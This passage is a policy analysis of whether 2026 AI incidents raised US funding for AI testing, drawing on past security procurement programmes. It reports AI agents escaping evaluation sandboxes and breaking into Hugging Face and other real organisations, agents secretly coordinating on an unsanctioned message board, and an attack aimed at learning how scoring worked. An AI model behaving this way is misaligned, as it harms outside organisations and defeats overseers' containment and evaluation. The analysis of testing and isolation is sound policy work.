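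Haste is easiest to defend when there is no existing protection and the new equipment works, so the case for it is much weaker with the portal monitors. Customs officers already had a working monitor, so buying new ones quickly could gain only the improvement over the old ones. In the trials, the new monitors were slightly better in some respects and worse in others.

Wasteful spending is easier to defend when an agency tries to do the job properly. The Homeland Security inspector general criticised a $1 billion TSA contract that supplied some airports with very old phones. But AviationPros' *U.S. Gov't Got Little for $1 Billion Airport Security Contract* reports that he also acknowledged the agency had taken on an enormous task without enough money or staff to oversee the work. Some of the waste came from having too few people to supervise the spending. A few more contract officers would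 have cost very little compared with the contracts.

The case for speed was strongest in Iraq and Afghanistan, where bombs were killing soldiers every week and bomb-makers changed their designs in response to each new defence. A jammer that spent two years in trials might have been useless by the time it arrived. Often the only practical test was to send a device to a few units and see what happened. The lack of full testing beforehand made it more important to collect data from those units. Without that data, the army took the risk of using untested equipment and learned little from it.

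A separate programme for armoured trucks shows that wartime buying could be quick and careful. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the trucks his top purchasing priority in 2007, and manufacturers had delivered thousands by the end of 2008. GAO credited the programme with using only proven technology, keeping its requirements to a minimum, and testing vehicles while production went on. V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts had been used in southern Africa for decades, and the manufacturers already knew how to build the trucks and the army how to test them. However, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that the trucks saved no more lives than cheaper vehicles with medium armour.

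### When fast money bought something that worked

| Programme | Speed of the money | Standards or tests when buying began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage scanners after TWA 800 | Months | A certification standard, with no airport trials | Working scanners, barely used |
| Baggage scanners after 11 September | Months | The same kind of certification, with several models on sale | Nearly all bags screened, at a high running cost |
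| New portal monitors | About four years | No agreed measure of success until 2008 | Cancelled after three failed field trials |
| BioWatch upgrade | Several years | No performance requirements for the existing network | Cancelled before deployment |
| Counter-bomb devices | Under three years from the invasion of Iraq to a dedicated organisation | No consistent way to measure results | Some useful equipment, but little proof of which |
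| Armoured trucks | Months from becoming a priority | Known designs and blast tests | Thousands delivered quickly, with lives saved disputed |

These cases suggest that money after a shock works best where tests and standards already exist. The baggage scanner and armoured truck programmes had them, unlike the other three, and the government got working scanners and trucks in large numbers. Chatham House found that crises mostly speed up the work of existing institutions. It recommends investing in AI safety institutes and agreeing in advance on procedures that governments can activate in an emergency.

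Another possible explanation is that easier technical problems produce both early standards and working machines. Hospitals had used computed tomography for years before FAA applied it to suitcases, whereas identifying nuclear material inside a moving truck is much harder. The thermal neutron scanner is some evidence against this explanation, because FAA nearly required airlines to buy it when the agency had no sound standard, and an easier technology was available only a few years later. But these cases are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since auditors tend to write about programmes that went wrong.

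Standards also solved only part of the problem. The scanners that the FAA certified in the 1990s were hardly used because nobody was required to use them, and they raised false alarms because the laboratory's test suitcases had contained no food. A test of an AI model could mislead in the same way if its tasks or safeguards differed from those in actual use. In 2002, the TSA had a good standard for scanners but no plan for fitting them into airports.

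Putting one organisation in charge helped most with baggage, where TSA could buy and run equipment that the airlines had avoided paying for, and least with the portal monitors, where the buyer also ran the tests. If Congress gives a single body the money for AI testing, it could copy the condition it placed on the monitors and release funds for a large new testing system only after a separate organisation has tried it on real models.

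Preparing for AI testing would require more than a stock of finished tests, because tests of frontier models go out of date much faster than the FAA's 1994 certification, which was still useful seven years later. Written threat definitions, access agreements, trained staff and rules for deciding whether a test is good enough would last longer. With those in place, an agency could spend emergency money on building new tests without first having to work out what the tests should measure.

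## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 raised testing budgets

According to focusing-event theory, budgets stay flat until a shock and jump soon after it. Two events in 2026 could have raised American spending on AI testing. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws at scale. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The theory would predict a larger response to the break-in, because it was a real attack on another company, whereas Mythos showed what an attacker might do with a model.

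CAISI had received $10 million in each of three fiscal years, and the administration had prepared its $27 million request for 2027 before Mythos came out. If Congress eventually provides $27 million, it may only be accepting that earlier plan. It is harder to tell when other support began. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the appropriators in April to ask for full funding of NIST's AI work, but they based their case on America's lead in a fast-developing technology, an argument they could have made in any recent year.

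### What followed for CAISI's money

A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Sum for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Administration publishes its request, prepared before Mythos | $27m for 2027 |
| 2 June | Date on the draft Great American AI Act | $300m over three years, if Congress passed and funded it |
| 18 June | Rep. Jay Obernolte introduces H.R. 9363 | $20m a year for six years, on the same condition |
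| 25 June | Obernolte offers an amendment and withdraws it | $100m a year |
| July | OpenAI's disclosure, then a House hearing the next day | About $100m a year, in Obernolte's estimate |
| By August | OpenAI asks policymakers to support CAISI | — |
| 2 September | President signs the stopgap law | Roughly the 2026 level |
| 8 November | Associated Press reports CAISI's allocation | $10m a year |

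In the days after Mythos came out, the White House hastily set up a cross-agency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a meeting, according to IFP. Weeks later CISA, the agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. Officials could set up the task force and hold the meeting on their existing salaries, and the executive order of 2 June also relied on existing budgets. The order directed the government's personnel office to hire more cyber specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruitment scheme launched the previous December. The scheme had brought in just 10 people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

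Legislators were considering larger sums by then. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay some experts more than the usual federal limits. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would also have required CAISI to license the outside auditors that large developers would have to hire, and to receive the auditors' reports. Some of that money would therefore have paid for supervising auditors instead of testing models.

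The U.S. House bill H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is much narrower. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, for a total of $120 million. The annual amount is $7 million less than the administration had requested before Mythos.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Its Republican chair, Brian Babin, said he wanted a higher figure but not one that would "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment without a vote, although the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

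All of that happened before OpenAI's disclosure. At the July hearing, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the attack on Hugging Face "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", as FedScoop reports. He then repeated his June estimate of about $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources, but the president had already asked Congress for more than twice CAISI's appropriation, so his answer doesn't show that the administration had raised its target.

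By August, OpenAI had called for more money and support for CAISI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The timing doesn't show whether the company was responding to its own incident. OpenAI also stands to gain from a better-funded public tester, because taxpayers would pay for tests it could use and its rivals might face the same scrutiny.

Britain had the same news and announced its extra £120 million for UK AISI about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. The incidents may have contributed to that increase, but they were not enough to produce one everywhere. One difference is that a British government with a majority can expect Parliament to approve new money in its annual Budget, while an American president has to persuade a Congress that often can't agree on any budget.

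### What the developers did

The developers could act without waiting for a legislature. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by having its attempts scored.) It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

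OpenAI's August pause slowed new model development and gave evaluators a little more time to prepare. Anthropic's halt stopped some outside testing until the company was ready to resume it. In September, after another agent got past network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause most other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations in which those models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The incidents therefore reduced some kinds of testing before they brought CAISI any new money.

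A pause can be very expensive for a developer without funding any tests. Similarly, a developer that moves engineers from building tests to securing its systems might spend the same amount on safety but produce fewer evaluations. That may be a sensible trade after a break-in, particularly one that started inside an evaluation.

### When the test is the source of the danger

The attack on Hugging Face arose from a cyber evaluation. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

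An evaluator of offensive cyber ability has to give a capable model tools and a reason to attack something. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the model may attack a real target. Suppose, with invented figures, that each evaluation has a 1% chance of causing an outside incident. An evaluator that runs 20 a year has an 18% chance of at least one incident. If a larger budget lets it run 60 a year with the same equipment, the chance rises to 45%. If better isolation cut the risk per evaluation to 0.2%, the chance would fall to 11%, even with 60 evaluations.

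Part of any increase should therefore pay for isolation, monitoring and staff who can stop a test. How tests are scored also matters. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told AP that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Such a check could miss a serious mistake along the way, and it could presumably also pass an agent that had left its test environment to get the answer.

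Obernolte used the break-in to argue for a larger CAISI, but it supports the case for only part of CAISI's work. A NIST standard for isolating test environments, with outside inspection, might have closed the hole in OpenAI's own environment, whereas more government tests of finished models would not have. Such a standard would also cost far less than $100 million a year, although somebody would have to enforce it.

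### Three explanations for the same $10 million

The simplest explanation is that the incidents had no effect on CAISI's funding. The $10 million reported in November is weak evidence for this, because Congress chose that figure in January, before either incident. The stopgap law, which the president signed about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, is better evidence. Congress could have included an exception for CAISI, but the figure AP reported two months after the signing suggests that it didn't.

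Another possibility is that the annual budget calendar has delayed the money. On 16 June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presented a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027. The figure usually given for the request is $27 million, and the $1 million difference could be a matter of accounting. Either way, NIST was still presenting roughly the plan it had made before Mythos. The 2028 request will be the first that officials have prepared with both events in mind.

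The calendar doesn't prevent an agency from asking for emergency money, though. In November 2026 a technical failure grounded flights across the United States. By the following week Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had asked Congress for $50.1 billion in emergency money to overhaul air traffic control, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on federal spending. Members of both parties were sceptical and wanted to know what had gone wrong before approving anything, so the request may fail. But Duffy made it under the same stopgap law that governs CAISI's funding, and no comparable request for CAISI is publicly known. The calendar can explain why Congress hasn't yet approved the $27 million, but not why the administration hasn't asked for more.

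The comparison with air travel has limits. A nationwide grounding directly affects a great many voters, and Duffy presumably had plans ready, since nobody could draft a $50.1 billion overhaul from nothing in a week. In earlier security programmes, too, rapid funding worked best when preparation had come first. CAISI can draw on IFP's $84 million costing, but it has no permanent director to promote it.

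The remaining explanation is that the White House responded by changing who controls testing. After Mythos, it gave the NSA, the Treasury and CISA the lead on a new testing scheme. CNA reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A president can reassign work almost immediately, but new money needs a vote in Congress, so reassigning work is an attractive response to a shock whether or not it improves any tests.

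This explanation fits the dates best, but it doesn't rule out the others. The NSA may have put more money into testing without publishing the sum. Congress may still increase CAISI's funding, although the changes could make an increase harder to justify. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told AP that government evaluators have an unclear mission if developers are also encouraged to hire their own. Appropriators could reasonably ask what CAISI would do that the NSA and private auditors would not.

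### What else changed

The stopgap budget is the biggest obstacle to measuring any effect. According to Steptoe, the parties are hundreds of billions of dollars apart on total spending, and some Democrats want to use the next funding bill to end the war in Iran. CAISI could go without an increase because of disputes unrelated to AI.

Gates and Szakal show that the House committee's 2027 bill would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million. If CAISI's base stayed at $11 million despite that cut, it would have received some protection. However, CAISI's leadership changes and its halt on publishing may have made legislators less willing to trust it with more money.

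The November election makes it harder to attribute any later increase to the incidents. Democrats won both chambers, and an earlier issue of Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) names Rosa DeLauro and Patty Murray as the likely leaders of the two appropriations committees. If CAISI's budget rises next year, the new majorities might have raised it without any incidents. But the incidents may also have helped Democrats win. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Because that question combines worries about dangerous models with local opposition to data centres, the poll can't show how many votes the incidents changed.

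Private funding for AI safety also rose in 2026, but it was already growing quickly. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety and related work roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Attributing the whole increase from 2025 to 2026 to the incidents would ignore this earlier growth.

### The figures that would decide it

The House committee approved its 2027 bill in May, after Mythos but before the attack on Hugging Face, and the Senate committee released its own in November, after both. If the documents accompanying the two bills each set a sum for CAISI, the difference would give a rough measure of the attack's effect on proposed funding. The comparison would have to account for the Senate bill's higher science funding in general, since it gives the National Science Foundation $8.8 billion, about 26% more than the House bill. If the House figure for CAISI were $20 million, a Senate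 figure of $25 million would be in line with that general increase, while $60 million would be hard to explain that way.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* offers weak evidence against a large increase in testing budgets. In its opening summary, the committee justifies AI research at NIST and other science agencies as a way to make the United States more competitive, and mentions neither incident. But a summary of an $81 billion bill leaves out a great deal, so the amount for CAISI would be much stronger evidence.

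The final 2027 figure would be even more informative. About $11 million would support the view that the incidents had no effect on CAISI's budget, and about $27 million would mean Congress had accepted the plan made before Mythos. Anything near IFP's $84 million or Obernolte's $100 million would be strong evidence of a delayed response. The date of the vote also matters, because if the outgoing Congress passed a large increase in December, the incoming majorities could not explain it. Tom Cole, who chairs the House committee, wants to pass as many full-year bills as possible, while Murray prefers a stopgap into early 2027 so that the new majority can shape the spending.

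A House vote on H.R. 9363 would reveal less, since an authorisation provides no money. The bill will also expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and Obernolte will then be in the minority. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, his co-author on the broader draft, is reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may advance it without him. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to respond quickly to incidents. The caucus could press for more money but cannot appropriate it.

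The administration's 2028 budget request should make its intentions clearer. It is legally due on 1 February 2027, although this year's came in April. Another request for about $28 million would mean that two shocks had not changed how much the administration wanted for CAISI. If the Treasury and CISA listed model testing separately, the request could also show whether funding had shifted along with control of testing, though most NSA spending would remain classified.
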